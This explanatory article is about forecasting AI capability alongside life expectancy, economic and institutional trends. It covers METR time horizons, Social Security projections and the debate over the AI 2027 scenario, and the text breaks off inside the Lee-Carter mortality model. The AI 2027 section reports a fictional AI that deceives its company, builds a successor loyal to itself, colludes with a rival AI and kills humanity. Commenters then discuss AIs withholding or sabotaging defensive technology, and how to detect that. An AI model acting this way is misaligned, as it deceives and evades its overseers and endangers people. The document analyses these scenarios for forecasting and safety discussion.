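# Forecasting health, economic and institutional trends together with AI capability

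## What it means to forecast AI and society together

Forecasting AI and society together means projecting AI capabilities alongside measured social trends, such as life expectancy, economic growth or the quality of democratic institutions, and working out how one affects the other. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that most AI forecasting methods aim to predict when systems will first show some ability. Fewer aim to predict how the technology will spread or affect society. Demographers and economists publish projections to 2050 and beyond, but often without separately accounting for AI. A joint forecast connects these two bodies of work, either loosely or tightly.

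Life expectancy in the United States in 2050 is a convenient example because several groups have projected it. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026), written for the Social Security Administration, which runs the US public pension programme, projects a rise from 79.0 years in 2025 to 81.2 in 2050. This is a *period* figure, meaning how long people would live on average if they faced 2050's death rates at every age. A *cohort* figure instead uses the death rates expected in each year of people's lives, and for babies born in 2050 it is 86.1. The choice matters a good deal when forecasting the effects of AI, since a cure found in 2070 would lengthen those babies' lives but not change the period figure for 2050. The period figure, 81.2, is the one to keep in mind.

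### Capability, diffusion and outcome

For AI to add a year to a national life expectancy of 81.2 years, a system would first have to do something useful, such as identify a promising drug. A company would then have to run the trials, a regulator approve the drug, insurers pay for it and doctors prescribe it. Deaths would fall only after all of these steps, and the national average would hardly change unless the disease had been killing a great many people.

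*AI capability* is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from first availability to wide use. An *outcome trend* is a series of measurements of society over time, such as life expectancy. People who talk about "the impact of AI" can mean any of these, and they often switch between them within a sentence.

Sarma and colleagues make much the same distinctions, and they give an example of two forecasts that sound incompatible but may both be right. An AI researcher expects artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), by 2030, while an economist expects no major effect on labour until 2045. The researcher is forecasting a capability and the economist an outcome, and AGI could take fifteen years to spread widely enough to have a major effect on labour.

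In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and warn against assuming that the old delays will hold for AI. But the ChatGPT figure counts users, while the electricity figure measures the time between first adoption and higher productivity. People could adopt a chatbot quickly and still wait a long time for any change in productivity, let alone in death rates.

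In a 2023 survey, AI researchers forecast a long gap between AI capability and its consequences. The median estimate for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is presumably the time AI would take to spread through the economy, and part is probably an effect of wording, since Sarma and colleagues list the gap as an example of how much survey answers change when the question does.

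Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, argue that forecasting those effects requires forecasting both capability and diffusion. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. To separate the two questions, they described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and told respondents that these descriptions covered only capability, and that regulation, social norms or trouble fitting AI into existing work might still delay its use. The separation is not quite complete, because respondents were to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today, and cost also affects diffusion.

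An AI capability can affect health by several routes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes reasoning from members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep those deaths high. Several others replied that AI might reduce the poverty. A forecast that considered only new treatments would miss this possible effect.

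### Projections, scenarios and probabilities

Climate researchers had to define their forecasting terms long before AI researchers did. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a chapter from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defines a *projection* in the general sense as any description of the future and the path leading to it. A projection becomes a *forecast* when someone calls it the most likely one. A *scenario* is a coherent, plausible description of a possible future, presented without a claim that it will happen.

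The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle, has published both a forecast and a scenario for American health. In *Increases in U.S. life expectancy forecasted to stall by 2050* (2024), IHME forecasts a life expectancy of 80.4 years in 2050 and calls its forecasts "the most likely future". It also calculated that 12.4 million deaths could be averted if major risk factors such as obesity, high blood sugar and high blood pressure disappeared by 2050, but this is a scenario to which it assigns no probability.

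IHME's forecast of life expectancy in 2050 is only 0.8 years below Social Security's (80.4 versus 81.2), but the two differ more on how much it will rise. Bye and colleagues, the Social Security actuaries, start from 77.4 in 2022 and expect a gain of 3.8 years, while IHME starts from 78.3 and expects a gain of 2.1. IHME attributes the slowdown in gains to rising obesity. Two competent groups can differ this much without either mentioning AI.

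A *probability forecast* assigns probabilities across a range of values, such as "there is a one-in-ten chance that life expectancy in 2050 will be below 79" (the numbers are invented). In *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the Social Security Administration describes its "intermediate" assumptions as a best estimate and uses them as the centre of a separate set of probability projections. It also runs a "low-cost" and a "high-cost" set. The names refer to costs for the pension fund, so in the low-cost set death rates fall more slowly and people die sooner. In the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the annual account of the programme's finances, the trustees call long-range costs as extreme as those two sets produce "very unlikely", without giving a numerical probability.

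AI forecasters use the word "scenario" more loosely than the IPCC does. Karger and colleagues asked each respondent how probable the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were, and the average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress. The IPCC chapter mentions an argument that a scenario with a probability attached needs its own name, as something between a scenario and a forecast. AI forecasters have not widely adopted such a name, so readers have to check whether each scenario has a probability attached.

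### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of one quantity on the assumption that another takes a stated value or course. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in June and July 2026, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 85 years by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 95 if it is rapid. An *unconditional* forecast takes everything into account, including the forecaster's own doubts about how AI will develop. If *L* stands for life expectancy in 2050 and *E* for an average over what a person thinks possible, a simple sum links the two kinds:

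*E(L) = P(slow) × E(L | slow) + P(moderate) × E(L | moderate) + P(rapid) × E(L | rapid)*

Each *P* is the probability of a scenario, and the vertical bar means "given". A forecaster might give slow and moderate progress 40% each and rapid progress 20%, and expect 81, 82 and 85 years respectively (again, invented numbers). The unconditional figure is then 32.4 + 32.8 + 17.0 = 82.2 years. The main reason to ask for the conditional figures as well is that someone who sees only the 82.2 cannot tell whether the forecaster doubts that AI will advance or doubts that it will help. The sum works for averages, but panels usually publish medians, which need not add up this way.

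The ten-year gap between the conditional forecasts of 85 and 95 also doesn't isolate AI's effect on life expectancy. A world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways, such as having had more investment or calmer politics, and panellists are free to include those differences in their forecasts.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

Modellers call a variable *exogenous* when they supply it and *endogenous* when the model calculates it. Life expectancy in the Social Security projections is endogenous, because it is calculated from projected death rates. The trustees choose how fast death rates will eventually fall for each age group and cause of death. Their actuaries start from the trend between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years 2020 to 2023, and reach the chosen rates of decline by 2050. These chosen rates are exogenous, and they almost entirely determine projected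 life expectancy. In the intermediate set of assumptions, the overall death rate, adjusted for age and sex, falls by an average of 0.73% a year to 2100, compared with 0.25% in the low-cost set and 1.28% in the high-cost set.

Productivity, like mortality, is a basic assumption that the Social Security Administration sets outside the calculation, so a productivity boom does not by itself raise projected life expectancy. AI capability is not one of the basic assumptions. If the trustees expected AI to speed up medicine, they would have to account for it by assuming a faster decline in death rates.

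### Three degrees of integration

The loosest way to combine forecasts is to lay them side by side. A planner might put the 81.2 years for 2050 next to the community forecast on Metaculus, a prediction platform, which in early 2026 had AGI arriving in about 2033. The two forecasts are not connected, so the 81.2 years would not change if the AGI date moved to 2028 or 2060.

It is also unclear how much of AI's effect the Social Security figure of 81.2 already includes. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* defines a future baseline as a projected set of conditions that excludes the driving factor of interest. Here, that would be life expectancy without any extra effect of AI. The Social Security figure does not quite fit this definition because it is a best estimate based on a historical record in which medical advances helped lower death rates. Some of AI's contribution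 to medicine may be a continuation of those advances, so a planner who adds a further gain for AI could count the same progress twice.

A tighter method makes the outcome conditional on a path of AI capability. It can be written as *L = B + f(C)*, where *L* is the outcome, *B* is the baseline, *C* is the path of capability and *f* is the *response function*, the rule that turns a change in capability into a change in the outcome. A modeller states *f* explicitly, while a member of an expert panel applies it mentally and reports only the result. Both give the planner different life expectancies for different AI futures. Bye and colleagues project a life expectancy of 85.3 years for 2100, almost the same as the 85 that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for slow AI progress. The match may be a coincidence, but a planner who expects rapid progress should hesitate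 to treat the official figure as neutral about AI.

A conditional forecast takes AI capability as given and predicts its effects on society. The most tightly coupled method also models society's effects on capability, so that next year's capability depends on this year's economy and politics. The most obvious of these effects is financial. If AI raises output and profits, investors can pay for more chips and larger training runs. AI systems that take over part of a researcher's job also speed up the research that produces their successors. Governments may respond to voters who have lost their jobs by restricting what companies can build or sell. Alongside technical causes, Sarma and colleagues list credit tightening, public backlash and regulatory intervention as possible causes of a new "AI winter", a long lull in progress. These three depend on how society is faring, so a conditional forecast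 includes them only if its author writes them into the scenario.

Even life expectancy could be part of such a loop, since longer lives mean more pensioners and higher public spending, and perhaps less money for research. Modellers have to judge whether to include that link. Every loop needs a quantitative rule, and there is little history from which to estimate the rules that involve AI. A conditional forecast leaves more out, but makes it easier to see which assumption produced the answer.

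### Where the methods come from

Researchers were modelling many social trends together decades before the current interest in AI. In the 1970s they built global models such as World3, used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which linked population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. Integrated assessment models came next. These join submodels from several fields, such as the economy and the climate, so that each can affect the others. International Futures, a model of long-run development, is of the same type. According to the IPCC, many early climate impact studies concentrated on the changing climate and gave too little thought to the society it would affect, a limitation similar to that of forecasting AI capability alone. Models specific to AI arrived in the 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) projected when available computing power would match estimates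 of what human-level AI requires, and Tom Davidson (2023) added the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The research group Epoch AI later linked AI investment to economic growth in its GATE model. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people about AI's capabilities, adoption and social effects, published its first results in November 2025.

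## The argument that capability-only forecasts leave out parallel change

Someone who forecasts only AI capability implicitly assumes that everything else will stay roughly as it is. This assumption may do little harm over a year or two. Over five years in which AI overtakes people at every task, it can undermine the forecast, because the same AI would presumably be changing medicine, industry and defence along the way. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raised this objection to a much-discussed scenario about superhuman AI.

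### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The scenario has two endings, and Buterin's criticism concerns the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain keeps using a system that shows signs of working against it. That system designs a successor loyal to itself rather than to the company. The leading American and Chinese systems then make a secret deal and are replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons silently infect almost everyone before Consensus-1 triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

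*AI 2027* forecasts social and economic change as well as AI capability. In the scenario, economic growth is "stratospheric" by 2028 and new medicines arrive weekly. By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases, poverty has ended and most people live on a luxurious basic income. The two countries with the leading AI projects also develop both weapons and defences, building insect-sized drones that poison soldiers and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. The gap in the scenario is that nobody outside those two projects gains any serious ability to defend themselves.

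### The objection, premise by premise

Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly than this, but he accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The leading AI rapidly gains enough economic and destructive power to kill everyone by mid-2030.
2. In the same scenario, cures for cancer and even ageing exist by 2029, along with mind uploading. (Buterin takes these dates from an infographic that accompanies the story.)
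3. Progress on that scale would also raise the economic and defensive capacities of everybody else.
4. The attack in 2030 therefore cannot fall on a world with roughly today's defences.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A cure for ageing would require a far better understanding of the immune system, and ways to make and deliver treatments to billions of people. Some of this would probably help against a virus too. Buterin makes a similar point about manufacturing, that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. This also assumes that a second-strongest AI exists and is on humanity's side, and most of the replies to him were about that assumption.

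Buterin extends the argument to hacking and persuasion. He expects software developers to remove bugs before release if their bug-finding AI is as good as the attackers'. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. This is thin support for the claim that critical systems can become almost impossible to break into. The direction of the claim is less controversial, since *AI 2027* also says in a footnote that the balance will eventually favour cyberdefence as AI improves. Buterin wants people to have their own AI systems to check what they read, as a defence against persuasion. He thinks universal adoption would be very difficult in so short a time, but that it may be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the main decisions.

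### The airborne disease example

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its *basic reproduction number*, R0: how many people one infected person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. If countermeasures push the number below 1, an outbreak shrinks. Buterin suggests that cleaner air (through filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light) could cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they quarantine, could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together that gives

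*4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18*

He puts the combined reduction at "perhaps 10-20x" and concludes that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could spread. He gives round numbers for the three factors and cites no trials for them.

Buterin's claim about measles depends on the upper part of his range. Textbooks usually put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1.0. A tenfold cut, at the bottom of his range, would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread among people with no immunity.

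Multiplying the three factors also assumes that the measures don't overlap. They would, because someone who quarantines at home infects few people at the office, so the office filters have fewer infections to prevent. A bigger assumption is that every measure reaches everyone. If the air filters reach only the places where half of all infections happen, transmission falls to ½ + ½ × ¼, or 62.5% of its old level, a 1.6-fold cut instead of a fourfold one. The table applies the same arithmetic to all three measures.

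| Share of transmission that each measure reaches | Combined cut | Measles, if R0 starts at 12 | Measles, if R0 starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 |

Each measure has to reach about 92% of transmission before measles stops spreading, even at the lower starting value. Somebody would have to install equipment in most of the world's homes, schools and buses, and people would have to obey the warnings. Buterin concedes that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in the present-day world. He answers that *AI 2027* isn't set in that world, and that a civilisation close to building nanobots could install air filters.

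A superintelligent designer could also make a pathogen more contagious than measles, and the one in the scenario spreads without symptoms. Against such a pathogen, Buterin relies mainly on devices that sequence viral material in the environment to detect viruses no one has seen before. He admits that his biological measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and our immune systems would have little defence against them.

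He argues that a high chance of an attack at least partly failing could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose, though he does not claim that people would win such a war. In his argument, the whole defence depends on three conditions: Consensus-1 must not control all the world's local security forces, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

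### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. He replied to the charge of inconsistency, "I don't see the contradiction." In his account, the leading AI companies spend 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors. The wonderful medicines are still developed, but nearly all of them by AI systems that are working together towards their own goals. People become healthier and richer but no better able to resist. He added that, as far as he could remember, he and his co-authors had not specified this in the scenario either way.

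Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made the same point more generally on Kokotajlo's thread. If the best AI systems are all allies, and one defensive technology would block their takeover, they can fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He thought hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. He also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any we could think of. That may be true, but it counts equally against every defence, so it doesn't help a forecaster tell a well-prepared world from an unprepared one.

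Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model had AI speeding up AI research, suggested on the same thread a way to check whether an AI was withholding defensive technology such as a vaccine or a sensor. The company's staff could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence against it, and the staff could train the behaviour away. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could similarly list the reforms OpenAI should adopt if it wants to avoid amassing unaccountable power. He expects that OpenAI is pursuing none of their top ten, yet people don't agree that this proves bad intent. An AI could likewise fund many showy defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it.

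Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the analogy too weak. He argued that OpenAI would change substantially if the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society pressed it for reforms, and that a company's staff have at least that much power over their own AI. Kokotajlo conceded this for a company whose staff distrust their AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trust it and worry about China instead. They disagreed largely about how suspicious people would be, which measurements of AI capability cannot settle.

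Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how large a lead has to be before rivals stop mattering. At the start of *AI 2027*, the other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Kokotajlo thinks that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an *aligned* AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals people intended. He expects aligning it to take more than three months of extra work. Davidson replied that rolling out physical infrastructure takes years and a takeover would too, so a six-month delay "seems fine".

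Both positions make sense if they are about different things. In *AI 2027* the robot economy would double in size about once a year on its own, and faster with human trade. A rival that starts from the same base six months later would then have about 71% as many factories, or half as many if the doubling time were six months, and neither gap looks hopeless. But by September 2027 OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Six months at that pace would amount to 26 years of research, although *AI 2027* expects progress to run into limits before then. Davidson's argument works well for factories and filters, and Kokotajlo's works well for a weapon that the defenders have not thought of. Slow construction would also delay Buterin's own filters, which the world doesn't yet have.

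Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risk of human extinction from AI, said on the thread that he had not read Buterin's essay. He repeated a question he had asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI: where is the AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, let alone invest heavily in fast defences. Two examples cannot show how often people prepare in time, but they are a fair warning against assuming that a defence will be installed because it could exist, which is the weakest point of the 18-fold figure.

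### Two claims with different support

Besides making a claim about defence, Buterin's essay argues that a forecaster who predicts that AI will cure cancer and ageing must also work out what else that AI would change. He is right about this, but he goes too far in calling the scenario's assumptions incompatible, because people could be healthy, rich and powerless at once. But Kokotajlo had to explain afterwards how that would happen, and his explanation adds a good deal to the scenario. It requires the leading companies to absorb their rivals within about a year, governments to let them, and the people in charge not to notice which defences are missing. The published scenario leaves out part of these forecasts about institutions.

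The defence claim, that countermeasures would defeat the attack or make it risky enough to deter the attacker, has much less support. It requires very wide deployment, at least one capable AI outside the attacker's control, and all three of Buterin's conditions. Buterin calls his own arguments speculative. Kokotajlo partly agreed with him, saying that real events would probably be messier than the scenario and that there had been pressure to keep it short and simple. He could imagine a messy war instead of a clean strike, but he still expected humanity to lose. He wrote that even if France's power grid could withstand superintelligent hackers, France would still have to beat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

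Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, with a page on defensive technologies that people could start on now, a page on the point where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and one to three pages on what follows, up to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on practical questions, such as who could build the loyal AI checkers before 2028, and whether OpenBrain's AI would by then be undermining them. Writing down who builds what, and when, forces a forecaster to notice trends that are easy to leave out of a general argument. Doing this for *AI 2027* would also have revealed the competitors missing from it.

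### Problems that grow alongside the remedies

Parallel change can also make things worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. To show what that might feel like, the paper imagines the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

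MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But human thought, elections and official procedures keep their old pace, so for the people involved it would be as if technology advanced normally while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also expect research to accelerate unevenly, with the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. If researchers have cured ageing by 2029, as in *AI 2027*, something has removed or got around the delays of clinical testing, and a forecaster then has to explain why similar delays would still hold up a vaccine or an air filter.

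MacAskill and Moorhouse's remedies against biological weapons, which are close to Buterin's, are indoor ultraviolet light, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems to track new pathogens. But the same technological progress would make gene synthesis cheaper and lower the skill needed to design a pathogen. They also note that attacking with a swarm of drones currently costs much less than defending against one. On balance, they think a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years.

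Economic growth could strengthen or weaken institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and are more likely to become democratic. Yet a ruler with an automated army and civil service would no longer need the cooperation of the people who now staff them. Authoritarian countries might also outgrow democracies by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules. A forecaster who knows only that AI will make a country much richer can't tell whether its score on a democracy index will rise or fall.

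MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress the order of events. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power before anyone has a superintelligence that might help prevent it, and the group would then control the superintelligence. New treaties and institutions take years to negotiate. Procurement or privacy rules may prevent officials from using the best AI systems at the critical moment. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the probability or size of few of these effects, so their paper is more useful for identifying the links a joint forecast should consider than for judging how strong those links are.

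In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations change slowly and adopt new technology cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions would then have time to adapt, since the use of AI would largely depend on how fast they change. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, by contrast, technology advances faster than institutions can adapt.

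The account that fits better may depend on how AI is being used. A hospital needs approvals, training and insurance before it can rely on an AI system, while someone who wants help making a pathogen needs none of these. So slow diffusion could hold back beneficial uses more than harmful ones, and a forecaster who applies the same delay to both would miss this.

### Official projections have the opposite gap

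Forecasters of population, health and public budgets often leave out AI, much as AI forecasters leave out social change. For example, the 2026 US Social Security projections assume that medical progress will continue at roughly its past pace. An AI breakthrough would not change these projections until the trustees assumed a faster decline in death rates.

At the trustees' intermediate rate of 0.73% a year, death rates fall by about 7% in a decade, and at the high-cost rate of 1.28% they fall by about 12%. A century of progress at the intermediate rate would cut death rates by about 52%. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not predict that a century of medical gains would reach patients within ten years, and their view of drug development suggests that it wouldn't. But if even a quarter of that progress reached patients in ten years, death rates would fall by about 17%, which is outside the trustees'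 range.

The combination of trends also matters. An AI boom might bring both faster productivity growth and longer lives. The trustees' low-cost set of assumptions instead pairs fast productivity growth with slow falls in death rates, and their high-cost set does the reverse. The trustees may be right to expect no such boom, but neither set shows what one would do to the programme's finances.

### The case for forecasting one trend

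Forecasters have good reasons to keep to a single trend. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that vague statements are more likely to be true. He added that it is also valuable to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely. Each added trend brings more assumptions. If a forecast makes five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That chance is higher if one claim coming true makes the others more likely, but the forecaster then has to know how the claims are related.

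*AI 2027* expresses more confidence in the part of its forecast that involves fewer interactions. For 2025 and 2026 it relies heavily on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and it calls that part "substantially more grounded" than the rest. From 2027 the effects of AI on the world begin to compound, which it says makes events much harder to predict. It also says that the step from AI that mostly does a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Part of the difference in confidence comes from 2026 being nearer when the forecast was made.

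A single-trend forecast is also easier to score. Anyone can compare a predicted test result or death rate for a given year with what happened. When a joint forecast of life expectancy turns out wrong, the mistake might lie in the expected capability, the speed of diffusion or the assumed effect on health, and readers can't tell which from the final figure alone. They can grade a scenario's dated predictions one at a time, but a good score on those is only weak evidence that the scenario is right about how the trends affect each other.

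These advantages are greatest over short periods, when other trends have little time to change, and for quantities that depend little on them. A forecaster can also make leaving out those trends less harmful by stating what the forecast holds fixed. An actuary could publish a death rate "if AI speeds up medicine no more than past technology did", and an AI forecaster could give a date for some capability "if governments impose no new limits". Neither would need to forecast the other's subject. This approach fails when the conclusion depends on the missing trend. For example, a forecast that AI will be able to design a lethal virus by 2030 can rest largely on AI capability, but a forecast that the virus will kill almost everyone also requires forecasting air filters, vaccines and governments.

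## Projecting each trend on its own

A joint forecast needs a baseline for each trend. Demographers can use more than a century of death records, while the best-known series on AI capability starts in 2019, so the baselines differ in quality and in how they fail.

### AI capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and runs each AI system on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *50% time horizon* as the task length, in human working time, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

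To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures. It can be written as

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If *β* is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

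METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Simply extending that trend put month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A doubling time of about four months fits more recent systems better. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, so a developer with a 16-hour system in spring 2026 would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven.

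In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, which suggests that the trend may not extend to work that relies on judgement.

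The slope of the trend is better established than any single point on it. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that shift would move a forecast date by only about five months.

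However, multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth could also speed up. METR's author notes that a system able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, so the curve should eventually bend upwards. In one timelines model, changing the assumption about how sharply it bends can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

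The tasks are also tidier than most work, which is a larger problem for anyone forecasting social outcomes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Even within AI companies the gap is wide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated from such data that the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months, but Naam argues that these horizons are growing much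 more slowly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI gives each system one score based on its results across many benchmarks, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same data. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and earlier scores can shift when it refits the index. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In June 2026 it was 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8), so a straight line gives about 176.5 for June 2027. Epoch AI calls this kind of extension "a naive forecast". A score of 176.5 also means nothing outside the index unless it is related to tasks people care about. According to Naam, five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

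Either measure can also produce a bad forecast when the pace of progress changes. The best score was 127.6 in April 2024, and Epoch AI puts the earlier rate of improvement at about 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected about 145 by June 2026, which is 17.5 points too low. That is an elevenfold error in the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb.

The pace may have changed again. From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found the company's own capability index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's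 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreeing that AI speeds up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". Anyone choosing a capability baseline today has to decide whether to treat the last year as the new trend or as an exception.

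### Health

The standard statistical forecast of mortality comes from *Modeling and Forecasting U.S. Mortality* by Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter (1992). Demographers feed it a table of past death rates, with a row for each age group and a column for each year. The model is

*log m(x,t) = a_x + b_x k_t + error*

Here *m(x,t)* is the death rate of age group *x* in year *t*. The term *a_x* is the average of the logarithm of that group's death rate over the whole period, so it is much higher for 80-year-olds than for 10-year-olds. The term *k_t* is a single number for each year that tracks the general level of mortality and falls as people live longer. The term *b_x* measures how strongly the death rate of age group *x* responds when *k_t* changes. Because many combinations of *b* and *k* would fit equally well, Lee and Carter required the *b* values to sum to 1 and the *k* values to sum to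 0.

Only *k_t* changes over time, so forecasting hundreds of death rates comes down to forecasting one series. Lee and Carter treated it as a random walk with drift:

*k_t = k_(t−1) + d + e_t*

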